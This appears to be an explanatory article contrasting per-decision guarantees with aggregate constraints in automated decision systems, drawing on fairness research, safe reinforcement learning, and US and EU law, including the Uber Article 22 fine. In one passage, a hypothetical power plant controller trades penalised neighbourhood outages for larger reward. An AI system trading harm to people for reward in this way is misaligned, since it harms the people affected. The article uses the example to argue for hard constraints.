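# Guarantees for each automated decision and constraints on the average: what each can promise

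## The difference between binding every decision and binding the average

An automated decision system is software that takes in information about a case and produces a decision, such as whether a bank grants a loan, which applicants an employer interviews, how much insulin a pump delivers, or whether a chatbot answers a request. UK data protection law uses the term more narrowly. Draft guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), limits it to decisions that have no meaningful human involvement and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

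Automated decision systems are usually built to maximize or minimize a quantity, called the objective, such as profit or the rate of wrong predictions. A constraint is a condition that must hold even when breaking it would improve the objective. An instance-level guarantee is a promise that a condition holds for every decision the system makes. An aggregate constraint is a condition on an average, rate or total over many decisions, and individual decisions may break it. "The pump never delivers more than 10 units in an hour" is an instance-level guarantee. "Fewer than 2% of patients have an episode of low blood sugar in a month" is an aggregate constraint, and a hospital can meet it even if one patient has an episode every night.

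A cost is a number that measures how harmful a decision is. By convention, a decision is acceptable when its cost is at most zero, and a negative cost shows how far the decision is within that limit. The expected value of a quantity is its average over a stated distribution of cases and over any random choices the system makes. If 90% of decisions have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +4, the expected cost is −0.9 + 0.4 = −0.5, which is well within the limit even though one decision in ten is unacceptable.

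### The two forms

Here, x is a case, g(x) is the cost of the system's decision in that case, X is a case picked at random from the distribution, and E is the expected value.

| | Instance-level guarantee | Aggregate constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | g(x) ≤ 0 for every case x | E[g(X)] ≤ 0 |
| In words | No decision costs more than zero | The average cost is zero or less |
| One decision costs +4 | The system has broken the rule | The system may still comply, if other costs are low enough |
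| Main term left to define | The set of cases | The distribution of cases |

Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, found that researchers in algorithmic fairness mostly try to equalise error rates or other measures in aggregate, across groups of people. They found that researchers in ethical decision making, who work on systems that plan sequences of actions, mostly want the system to follow a set of rules in every possible scenario.

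A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. A model gives each applicant a credit score from 0 to 100, and the lender approves everyone who scores 60 or more. It therefore approves 300 people in group A (50%) and 120 in group B (30%), 420 in all.

Suppose the lender sets the cost of an approval at 60 minus the applicant's score, and the cost of a refusal at zero. With the cut-off in place, no decision costs more than zero. Now take the cut-off away and require only that the average cost be at most zero. The lender may then approve an applicant who scores 40, at a cost of +20, because an approval at 90 costs −30 and the two together average −5. (Where the cost measures danger, this offsetting goes by the name of safety compensation.)

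Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, make the general objection that a constraint that holds only in expectation limits neither how often violations occur nor how large they can be at individual data points. The problem grows with the number of requirements. Suppose a loss above zero violates a requirement, and half of all cases have a loss of +1 on accuracy and −1 on privacy, while the other half have the reverse. Both losses average zero, so the system meets both aggregate constraints even though every case violates one of the two requirements.

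Some aggregate constraints have no single-decision counterpart. The lender's two approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. A 5-point limit on that gap would be a form of group fairness, which requires a rate to be equal or close across groups. None of the 420 approvals breaks such a limit by itself, and neither does any refusal, because the gap is a property of the whole list of applicants. Individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for people who are similar for the task at hand, does bind each pair of applicants. Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, write group constraints in a standard form: choose the classifier f with the smallest expected error, subject to ψ(f) ≤ μ, where ψ(f) measures the disparity between groups and μ is the tolerance. In the title, "instance-level impact" means the influence of each training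 example on the model's predictions. The paper offers no guarantee for single decisions, though its title may suggest one.

### What a rule still has to specify

Neither formula can be used until someone has settled which cases it covers, and even what counts as one decision is open to argument. According to *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, a note by the law firm Wiggin on the UK draft, the regulator proposes to interpret "decision" as "a conclusion or outcome reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. That looks broad enough to include the credit score as well as the lender's approval or refusal.

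Boero and colleagues define "every" as "with probability one over the data distribution", which leaves out any kind of case that the distribution never produces. Developers also have only a sample from that distribution, and a toy problem in the same paper shows the consequence. The task is to choose a number θ as close to 1 as possible, provided that θ never exceeds x, a random number between 0 and 1. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the only choice that always complies is θ = 0. Someone who has 1,000 sampled values of x, and obeys the rule on all of them, will instead choose the smallest value in the sample. If all values of x are equally likely, that will be around 0.001, and about one new case in a thousand will break the rule. The definition of successful learning in *Everywhere Learning* therefore requires a model to comply on nearly every new case, with probability at least 1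 − ε for some small ε.

The distribution matters even more for an aggregate constraint, because whether the constraint is met can change while every decision procedure stays the same. If the lender has to keep its overall approval rate at or below 40%, it fails at 42%. If the group sizes were swapped, so that 400 applicants came from A and 600 from B, and the cut-off and each group's approval rate stayed the same, the lender would approve 200 + 180 = 380 people, or 38%, and pass.

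The distribution also determines which errors count in training. Boero and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a team of AI agents, following a set plan, would solve a given programming task. The tasks came from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP, with far fewer training examples from HumanEval. A model trained to minimise the average loss (a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the right answer) did worse on HumanEval, which carried little weight in the average. The researchers then put a ceiling on the loss of each training example, with some slack for the hardest ones. On HumanEval, loss fell by 11.2% and accuracy rose by 10.0%. On MBPP, loss rose by 41.1% but accuracy fell by only 0.7%, so the ceiling mostly reduced the model's confidence on MBPP examples that it still got right.

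Constraints also differ in the time span they cover. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to choose sequences of actions, a limit can apply to each step or to the total over a whole run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing a safety constraint, which differ in time span and in whether they bind an expected value, a probability or every run. It shows that a budget for the total, if it must hold in every run, converts exactly into a limit on each step, which may use no more than what remains of the budget. With a budget of 2, and two steps that have used 0.9 and 0.8, the third may use at most 0.3. The conversion requires that no step use a negative amount, because otherwise the system might exceed the budget early and make up the excess later.

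Finally, both forms of constraint depend on whose costs are measured. The lender above scored every refusal at zero. An applicant with a score of 75 who was refused by mistake would rate that refusal very differently, but neither form of constraint accounts for the mistake under the lender's measure. Nashed and colleagues note the opposite gap in fairness research, where most formal definitions represent only the people the system decides about, and rarely others with a stake, such as the dependants of a person up for parole.

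### Constraints and changes to the reward

Instead of adding a constraint, a developer who wants to stop some behaviour can change the reward, the number that the system learns or plans to maximise. In 2023, Nashed and colleagues described this as the most popular and easiest way to modify such systems, but also the least effective. It comes with no formal guarantee, because no general theory predicts how the system will behave once it has optimised again under the new reward. The system will also always accept a penalty now if the future reward is large enough. Their running example is a power plant that can cut off neighbourhoods when demand exceeds supply. Suppose its designer sets a penalty of 100 for an outage, and the plant gains 1 for each hour of cheap running. An outage then increases the total reward if it makes more than 100 extra hours of cheap running possible.

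A constraint rules out that trade. Nashed and colleagues call it the "only method that guarantees instance-level behavior" among the interventions they review. But they add that a developer may also set a constraint on aggregate or expected behaviour, in which case individual decisions may have no guarantee. A reader who hears that a system "has constraints" therefore learns very little without knowing which form they take. With either form, a planning system obeys its constraints within its own model of the world, and where that model is wrong, its real decisions can still break them.

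The case against relying on rewards also applies to prediction, where the equivalent is adding a penalty term to the loss. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty with a fixed weight is often the wrong tool for a non-negotiable requirement. One of their examples is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and cos x is about 0.87. If the limit is replaced by a penalty, so that the quantity to minimise is cos x + c · sin x for some fixed weight c, no value of c gives π/6. For every c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x = 1, twice the limit. For every c above 1, it is at x = 0, which stays further below the limit than necessary and leaves cos x at 1.

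The failure comes from the shape of the two curves. For convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), a correct weight exists, but practitioners rarely know it in advance and have to search for it. In a replication of an earlier experiment, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to find a weight that met the target of keeping about half of a neural network's parameters. A method built for constraints can reach the target in one run.

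Their more basic complaint is about accountability. A constraint states a level, such as a fairness gap of zero, and anyone with access can check whether a finished model meets it. Lowering a penalty weight, which states no level, relaxes the requirement just as raising a limit would, but it passes for routine tuning. They concede that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data.

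None of this makes a constraint apply to each decision. In another of their demonstrations, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried produced that figure, while a method that adjusts the weight during training produced it across a broad range of settings. The requirement still applied only to the average, so any single prediction could fall below 70%.

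### When one form implies the other

A bound on every case implies the same bound on the average. If no g(x) exceeds zero, no weighted average of them can either, so the bound on the average holds however the mix of cases changes. But it applies only to the quantity being bounded. The lender's cut-off ensures that every approved applicant scores at least 60, so the average approved score is at least 60, this year and next. The cut-off doesn't limit the gap between the two groups' approval rates, which is 20 percentage points even though every decision follows the cut-off.

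In the other direction, an average gives only a little information about individual cases. By Markov's inequality, if a cost is never negative, the share of cases in which it reaches a level a is at most the average cost divided by a. If a share p of cases costs at least 10 each, those cases alone contribute at least 10p to the average, so with an average of 0.5, p can be at most 5%, or 50 of the lender's 1,000 applicants. This limit can be reached, since 50 applicants at a cost of 10 and 950 at zero average exactly 0.5.

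The average does not determine who the 50 are. All of them could belong to group B, in which case one in eight of its members would bear a cost of 10. The inequality also puts no useful cap on the worst case, since one applicant could bear a cost of 500 while the other 999 bear none.

Markov's inequality gives no useful bound when the average is close to the limit. Suppose the rule is that cost should not exceed 0.5, and the lender can show only that the average is 0.5. The inequality then gives 0.5 divided by 0.5, or 100%, as the largest possible share of applicants at or above the limit. The true worst case is nearly as bad, since 999 of 1,000 applicants can have a cost of 0.5005, just over the limit, if the last one has a cost of zero. Boero and colleagues can therefore object that an average does not limit how often violations occur, even though the inequality does limit how often large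 costs occur. If costs can be negative, the average does not limit large costs either, because half the cases at +10 and half at −10 average zero.

There is one exception, which designers use. A constraint on the average ensures that almost every case complies if it requires the average violation to be exactly zero. Define the violation in a case as g(x) when g(x) is positive, and as zero otherwise. Violations are then never negative, so no case can offset another, and any group of violating cases with a probability above zero would pull the average above zero. "Almost" excludes only cases with zero probability, and there are none in a finite list like the lender's, where each applicant counts equally.

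*Learning Samples Importance* (Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, its training method keeps the average violation below a bound that shrinks towards zero with more data and richer models. At any finite stage the bound is small but not exactly zero, so Markov's inequality again limits only how often violations of a given size can occur. For example, an average violation of 0.01 is compatible with violations of 0.1 in a tenth of cases.

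A well-chosen cost can also turn an average into a limit on a probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, contains a recipe for this. Say that the chance of entering any unsafe state during a run of 100 steps should be at most 5%. Charge 0.9995 for each unsafe step and −0.0005 for each safe one. A run with N unsafe steps then costs N − 0.05 in total, so an expected total of at most zero means that the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.05. By Markov's inequality, the chance of one or more unsafe steps is then at most 5%. (If later steps count for less than earlier ones, as they often do in reinforcement learning, a small excess is possible.)

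Keeping the chance of an unsafe run below 5% does not guarantee that the constraint on the average is met. A robot that spends one run in every hundred entirely in unsafe states has only a 1% chance of an unsafe run, but it averages one unsafe step per run, twenty times what the constraint on the average allows.

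## Finding out which kind of promise the law requires

What a complainant has to prove, and which defences are open to the system's operator, are a better guide to the kind of promise a law requires than its wording, which is unreliable. US employment law, for example, protects "any individual", yet many claims under it rest on pass rates for whole groups. If one badly treated person is enough to establish a breach, and good figures for everyone else are no defence, the law imposes an instance-level duty. If the complainant has to show that a rate differs between groups, the law works as an aggregate constraint, and the operator can respond with other figures or a good reason for the gap.

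### Equal treatment of each person

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, makes it unlawful to discriminate against any individual over pay or conditions because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The leading case on how this applies to decision rules based on averages is the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department ran its own pension fund, which paid the same monthly pension to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Because women live longer on average, their pensions cost the fund more on average, so the department made women contribute 14.84% more than comparable men.

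Both sides accepted the statistics, but the Court held the surcharge unlawful because many women do not live as long as the average man. A woman who died early had taken home less pay throughout her career and got nothing extra in return. The department argued that without the surcharge men would subsidise women. The Court answered that lower-risk members subsidise higher-risk ones in any group insurance (unmarried workers help to pay for the pensions of married ones), and that Congress had ruled out sex as a basis for dividing the cost.

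The test in *Manhart* is whether an employer treats a person in a way that "but for that person's sex would be different". A developer can apply it to a single record by changing the recorded sex, running the system again and comparing the two results. A model that gives different results fails, even if its predictions are right on average for both sexes. The check does not detect a model that does not use sex but uses a close correlate of it, such as height.

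The Court set aside an order to refund the women, partly because the fund's administrators could reasonably have thought the surcharge lawful, and partly because such sudden liabilities could endanger pension funds. Five years later, in *Arizona v. Norris*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) applied its reasoning about the surcharge to a plan that took equal contributions from men and women but paid women a smaller monthly pension.

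In *Manhart*, the Court also rejected the reverse complaint, that equal contributions would discriminate against men because men on average collect fewer payments. It observed that even a completely neutral practice will have some disproportionate effect on one group or another. A law that tests rates therefore needs a way to decide which gaps matter.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

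In US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but excludes one group at a significantly higher rate than another. The Supreme Court first recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required anyone who wanted to transfer out of its labour department, where it had previously confined its black employees, to have a high school diploma or pass two aptitude tests. The requirements applied to everyone, and the Court had no proof of a racial motive. But they barred far more black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance.

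Courts developed a three-step procedure from *Griggs*. The worker must first show that the practice has a significantly unequal effect. The employer must then show that the requirement is related to the job. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by proving that the justification is a pretext. A gap in rates is therefore enough to begin the inquiry but not to decide the case, and an employer may lawfully keep a demanding but relevant test. Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII in 1991.

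The best-known measure of a "significant" gap is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose the lender in the earlier example were an employer, and its approvals were job offers. It selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.6. It could raise the ratio to 0.8 by selecting 40% of group B, which means 160 people instead of 120. It could also reach 0.8 by cutting group A's rate to 37.5%, which would turn away 75 more people from group A and help nobody in group B.

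A ratio of selection rates can also hide a large gap or exaggerate a small one. If an employer accepts 98% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.82 and passes, although the second group's rejection rate is ten times the first's. If it accepts 2% and 1.5%, the ratio is 0.75 and fails, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point. In small groups, chance alone can move the ratio across the threshold.

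The 80% figure is not a legal limit. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions in both directions, and the agencies that issued the guidelines can change them without Congress. An executive order of April 2025 also committed the federal government to ending reliance on disparate-impact liability in every field, as far as it can. The order can change which cases federal agencies pursue, but it cannot repeal the 1991 amendment to Title VII, under which workers can bring their own claims. An employer should therefore check the current guidelines before relying on the figure, and should not treat a ratio of 0.8 as a defence in court.

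### Whether a balanced final result excuses an unfair test

The two kinds of promise conflict most directly in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the post, they had to go through a selection process that began with a written exam, which all four failed. They sued, arguing that the exam disproportionately excluded black candidates and was unrelated to the job.

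About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the people who had passed. The appeals court called the method an affirmative-action programme, a label the state disputed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate as a percentage of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed the exam | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 68% |
| Won promotion | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 170% |

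The exam failed the four-fifths rule, but would have met it if five more black candidates had passed. White candidates were promoted at only 59% of the rate for black candidates. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

The Court disagreed, by five votes to four. Title VII gave each of the four employees a right to compete on job-related criteria, and an employer could not justify discrimination against some members of a group by treating other members well. Promoting 11 black candidates did not help the 22 others who had failed the exam. But the Court did not find the exam unlawful, and Connecticut could still win by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needed.

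Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had confused the purpose of the law with the method of proof. The employees had no direct evidence that anyone had discriminated against them personally. They had inferred it from their group's pass rates, and Powell argued that an employer must be free to respond with group figures of its own. Most of the lower courts that had considered the question agreed with him.

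The dissent was right that the evidence in *Teal* was aggregate. The pass rates don't show that any of the four would have passed a better exam. But the majority's rule doesn't require them to show that. It gives each person a right to a fair chance to get through each stage, and the proof of a violation is the rate test, applied to the stage that shut these people out.

An employer that filters applicants with software therefore needs to measure pass rates at every pass-fail stage. Suppose a CV screen passes 50% of group A and 30% of group B, but after later interviews 15% of each group get jobs. An audit of the hires would find a ratio of 1.0, but the screen's ratio is 0.6 and the employer would have to justify it. A regulator's approval may not help much either. When *Teal* reached the Court, federal agencies generally did not act against one component of a process if the final result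 was balanced, but they had said this was an enforcement choice and that rejected candidates could still sue.

Lowering the pass mark for the group that does worse would reduce the gap, but it conflicts with the duty to each person. If the lender approved group B at a lower score than group A, an applicant from group A who scored 59 could truthfully say they would have been approved but for their group. In 1991, Congress banned different cut-off scores by race, sex, religion or national origin on job-related tests. An employer can still change the test or the pass mark for everyone, as Connecticut did before the lawsuit when it set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the exam's unequal effect. Some methods for limiting a gap in rates require a person's group at the moment of decision and others don't, which can determine whether a method is lawful.

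### The end of the effects test in US credit rules

Until 2026, US credit law had a counterpart to disparate impact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974 and extended in 1976, forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants on the basis of race, sex, age and several other characteristics. From 1977, its implementing regulation, Regulation B, referred to an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. The official commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. Such a rule might reject women and minority applicants more often, but it would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

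The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for Regulation B, removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) provides that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact liability.

The agency bases its argument on the statutory text. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under some anti-discrimination laws, but only after examining each law's wording. Title VII refers to effects: it covers practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" a person of opportunities or "otherwise adversely affect" that person's status. ECOA has no equivalent phrase. When the Federal Reserve Board, which then ran the regulation, introduced the effects test in 1977, it relied only on what congressional committees had written about the bill.

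The case for the test is that the committees were explicit. A Senate report of 1976 stated that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a creditor's practices as well as its motives, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB concedes that a House report of the time is evidence that the act allows such claims. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues that the change guts the agency's enforcement of fair lending. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) said the agency was giving up a tool for weeding out unintended bias. That loss matters particularly for automated lending, because a model fitted to past repayments can produce a large gap that nobody intended. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal. Most opposed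 it, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a client note by the law firm Husch Blackwell, but the agency adopted the rule as proposed.

Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and since its 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. Applicants can sue lenders under ECOA, so a court could rule on the question in a private case. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig thought it unclear whether courts would agree with the agency. In a compliance guide written when the rule came out, Leung (2026) told lenders to prepare for immediate legal challenges.

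Lenders' approval rates still matter under other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims. Leung lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states whose laws recognise them. A lender with approval rates of 50% and 30% may therefore face no liability under the CFPB's effects test and still have to justify its scoring model in a state court. If it uses one model nationwide, that model must in effect meet the strictest state's requirement.

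Federal credit law has dropped its test on rates, but lenders' duties to each applicant under ECOA remain. A lender may not use race or sex to decide who gets a loan. Regulation B, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, still requires lenders to notify applicants of the lending decision, and a refused applicant has a right to the specific reasons.

### The European rule on automated decisions and the Uber fine

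Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, instead gives each person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give a point of view and contest the decision. Whether an organisation has breached the article does not depend on error rates or differences between groups.

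In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaching this right. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights organisation, and passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), a summary by the European Data Protection Board, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts when they detected signs of fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and closed accounts permanently when ratings stayed low. This took place between 2018 and 2022 and has since stopped.

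The French regulator, the CNIL, summarised the two steps of the reasoning in *Automated decisions* (2026). No human took part in the decisions, and they affected drivers significantly, because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money. Neither step required proof that any particular suspension was a mistake, and a driver who had committed fraud had the same right to a human decision as an honest one. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had committed a separate breach by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions.

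Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters reporter Toby Sterling that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Sterling's article, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives needless detours to raise the fare as one example of the suspected fraud. Uber also called the policies "historic" and said it had discontinued them years ago (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that no court had yet given a final decision.

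Uber's argument about how few drivers were affected bears directly on the difference between the two kinds of promise. The company told Sterling that the fine was disproportionate partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low customer ratings in 2021. The Dutch regulator reported in an earlier statement, *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, that Uber had about 120,000 drivers in Europe at the time of that case. If the total was similar in 2021, about one driver in 950 was affected. On that figure, Uber would easily have met an aggregate constraint such as "fewer than 1% of drivers may lose their accounts without human review".

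Article 22 contains no such threshold. If software alone closed one driver's account, and no exception applied, Uber breached its duty to that driver however well it treated the other 119,999. The number of people affected does matter for the size of the fine, because the GDPR requires regulators to weigh it, and Uber raised the number in that context. But the figure is incomplete, because it covers only one year and one ground for deactivation and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. The regulator has not published a total, as The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* noted.

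Turnover matters as well as the number of drivers. The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts the fine at about 1.85% of that, a little under half the maximum. A company could greatly underestimate its exposure if it multiplies a small number of cases by typical damages.

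The right itself may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let a company decide by automated means alone even where a human could have made the decision. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text.

### Rights to a procedure and the correctness of the result

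Human review, notice and explanation are instance-level guarantees, since each person has a right to them. They guarantee a procedure, and a decision that follows it can still be wrong.

The procedure has to be real. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard claims from drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). A designer therefore can't meet the duty by adding an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch regulator said that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the system and must use it when the case calls for it.

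The same judgment shows what a duty to each person means in practice. The court considered the drivers' requests for information one at a time. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused three of them, and that the evidence on the fourth was insufficient. Figures on how Uber handled requests in general would not have settled any of the four. To defend itself, an operator needs a record of who reviewed each case, what information the reviewer had, and whether the reviewer could change the result.

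Courts have also ruled on how much explanation a person can demand. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). The EU Court of Justice set the standard for all member states in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment was made.

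The Court held that the person must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, nor does a step-by-step description that only a specialist could follow. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

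An explanation of this kind can be accurate even when the decision is mistaken. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who scored 55 and explains that without an unpaid phone bill the score would have been 62, above the cut-off of 60. The explanation describes the model correctly, but if the bill belongs to someone else with the same name, the refusal is wrong. The applicant now knows what to challenge. If the lender had said only that the score was too low, the error would probably have gone unnoticed.

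California has adopted similar procedural rights. Regulations from the state's privacy agency apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

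A business covered by the rules must give notice before it uses the technology, explain on request how the technology reached a decision about a particular person, and generally let people opt out. It does not have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. For some decisions about hiring, pay and the allocation of work, it also does not have to offer one if the technology works for its intended purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Under that last exception, each person's right to opt out depends partly on how the system performs across many people, so an employer that relies on the exception needs evidence about individual decisions and about overall performance.

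Rights that people have to invoke protect only those who know about them. A survey by the Dutch regulator, reported by PPC Land, found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. A company that reviews decisions only on request can honour every request and still leave many mistakes uncorrected. Reviewing every serious decision, whether or not anyone asks, avoids that problem but costs more.

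But even human review of every case doesn't determine how many people suffer a wrong decision. Suppose a platform's software recommends suspending 1,000 drivers for fraud, 100 of them mistakenly. Qualified reviewers examine every case and catch 70 of the mistakes, leaving 30 honest drivers suspended. A rival with better software and no reviewers makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 suspensions. The rival wrongs fewer drivers, but unless an exception applies, it breaches Article 22 in all 1,000 cases, including the 980 in which the driver did commit fraud.

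To guarantee outcomes, a platform would have to promise never to suspend an honest driver. Nobody can be certain at the time of the decision which drivers are honest, so the only sure way to keep that promise is to suspend no one. A platform can more realistically promise to limit the share of suspensions that turn out to be mistaken. That is an aggregate constraint, and the platform would have to adopt it in addition to the review, notice and explanation it owes each driver.

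## Setting a constraint on group rates

A lender that has to keep the gap between two groups within a limit must first decide which rate to compare. Three of the four usual candidates depend on whether applicants would repay. Suppose 300 of the lender's 600 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 120 of the 400 in group B. These shares, 50% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. The lender approves 300 people in A, of whom 240 would repay, and 120 in B, of whom 96 would.

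In the table, G is an applicant's group, D = 1 means the lender approves the applicant, and Y = 1 means the applicant would repay. P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G) is the probability of approval among the members of a group who would repay. Each definition requires the quantity beside it to be the same in both groups.

| Definition | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate, P(D = 1 ∣ G) | 300/600 = 50% | 120/400 = 30% |
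| Equal opportunity | True positive rate, P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G) | 240/300 = 80% | 96/120 = 80% |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate, and also false positive rate, P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G) | 80%; 60/300 = 20% | 80%; 24/280 = 8.6% |
| Equal precision | Share of approvals that prove right, P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G) | 240/300 = 80% | 96/120 = 80% |

The lender meets equal opportunity and equal precision exactly, and fails the other two. A rule usually allows some tolerance, such as a gap of 5 percentage points.

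Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) as improvements on demographic parity. One of their objections to demographic parity is that it can rule out a perfect model. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 300 people in A and the 120 in B who would repay, and the gap in approval rates would still be 20 points.

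The denominators of group rates are easy to confuse. The false positive rate divides wrongful approvals by everyone who would default, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides them by everyone with a positive prediction. On that second definition, both of the lender's groups have a rate of 20%, so a lender that fails equalized odds on the first definition would pass. A rule that constrains a rate should therefore state the rate's numerator and denominator.

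The definitions also require different data. A lender can check demographic parity without any outcome data, and equal precision from the repayment records of its own customers. Equal opportunity and equalized odds also depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid. *A Clarification of the Nuances in the Fairness Metrics Landscape* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) points out that lenders know about repayment only for the people who got loans, so the lender has to estimate the rest.

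### Adjusting cut-offs after training

A lender can enforce a group constraint by leaving the trained model unchanged and changing how it uses the model's scores. In the procedure that Hardt and colleagues describe, the lender uses past applicants with known outcomes to calculate the shares of repayers and defaulters it would approve in each group at each possible cut-off. Plotting the two shares against each other gives a curve for each group that runs from refusing everyone to approving everyone.

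For equal opportunity, the lender picks a share of repayers to approve, finds the cut-off that gives this share in each group, and calculates the cost of its mistakes. It repeats this for other shares and keeps the one with the lowest cost. The result is one fixed cut-off for each group.

Equalized odds is harder to meet, because the shares of repayers and defaulters approved must both match across groups, and the two curves may meet only at their ends. The lender can solve this by mixing two cut-offs at random. It approves 80% of repayers in both groups, but 20% of defaulters in A and 8.6% in B, where the score separates repayers from defaulters better. Suppose that in B a cut-off of 65 would let through 84 repayers and 14 defaulters, and a cut-off of 45 would let through 108 repayers and 98 defaulters. The lender approves everyone in B who scores 65 or more, refuses everyone below 45, and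 tosses a fair coin for each of the 108 people in between. On average it approves 84 + 12 = 96 repayers (80%) and 14 + 42 = 56 defaulters (20%), which matches A.

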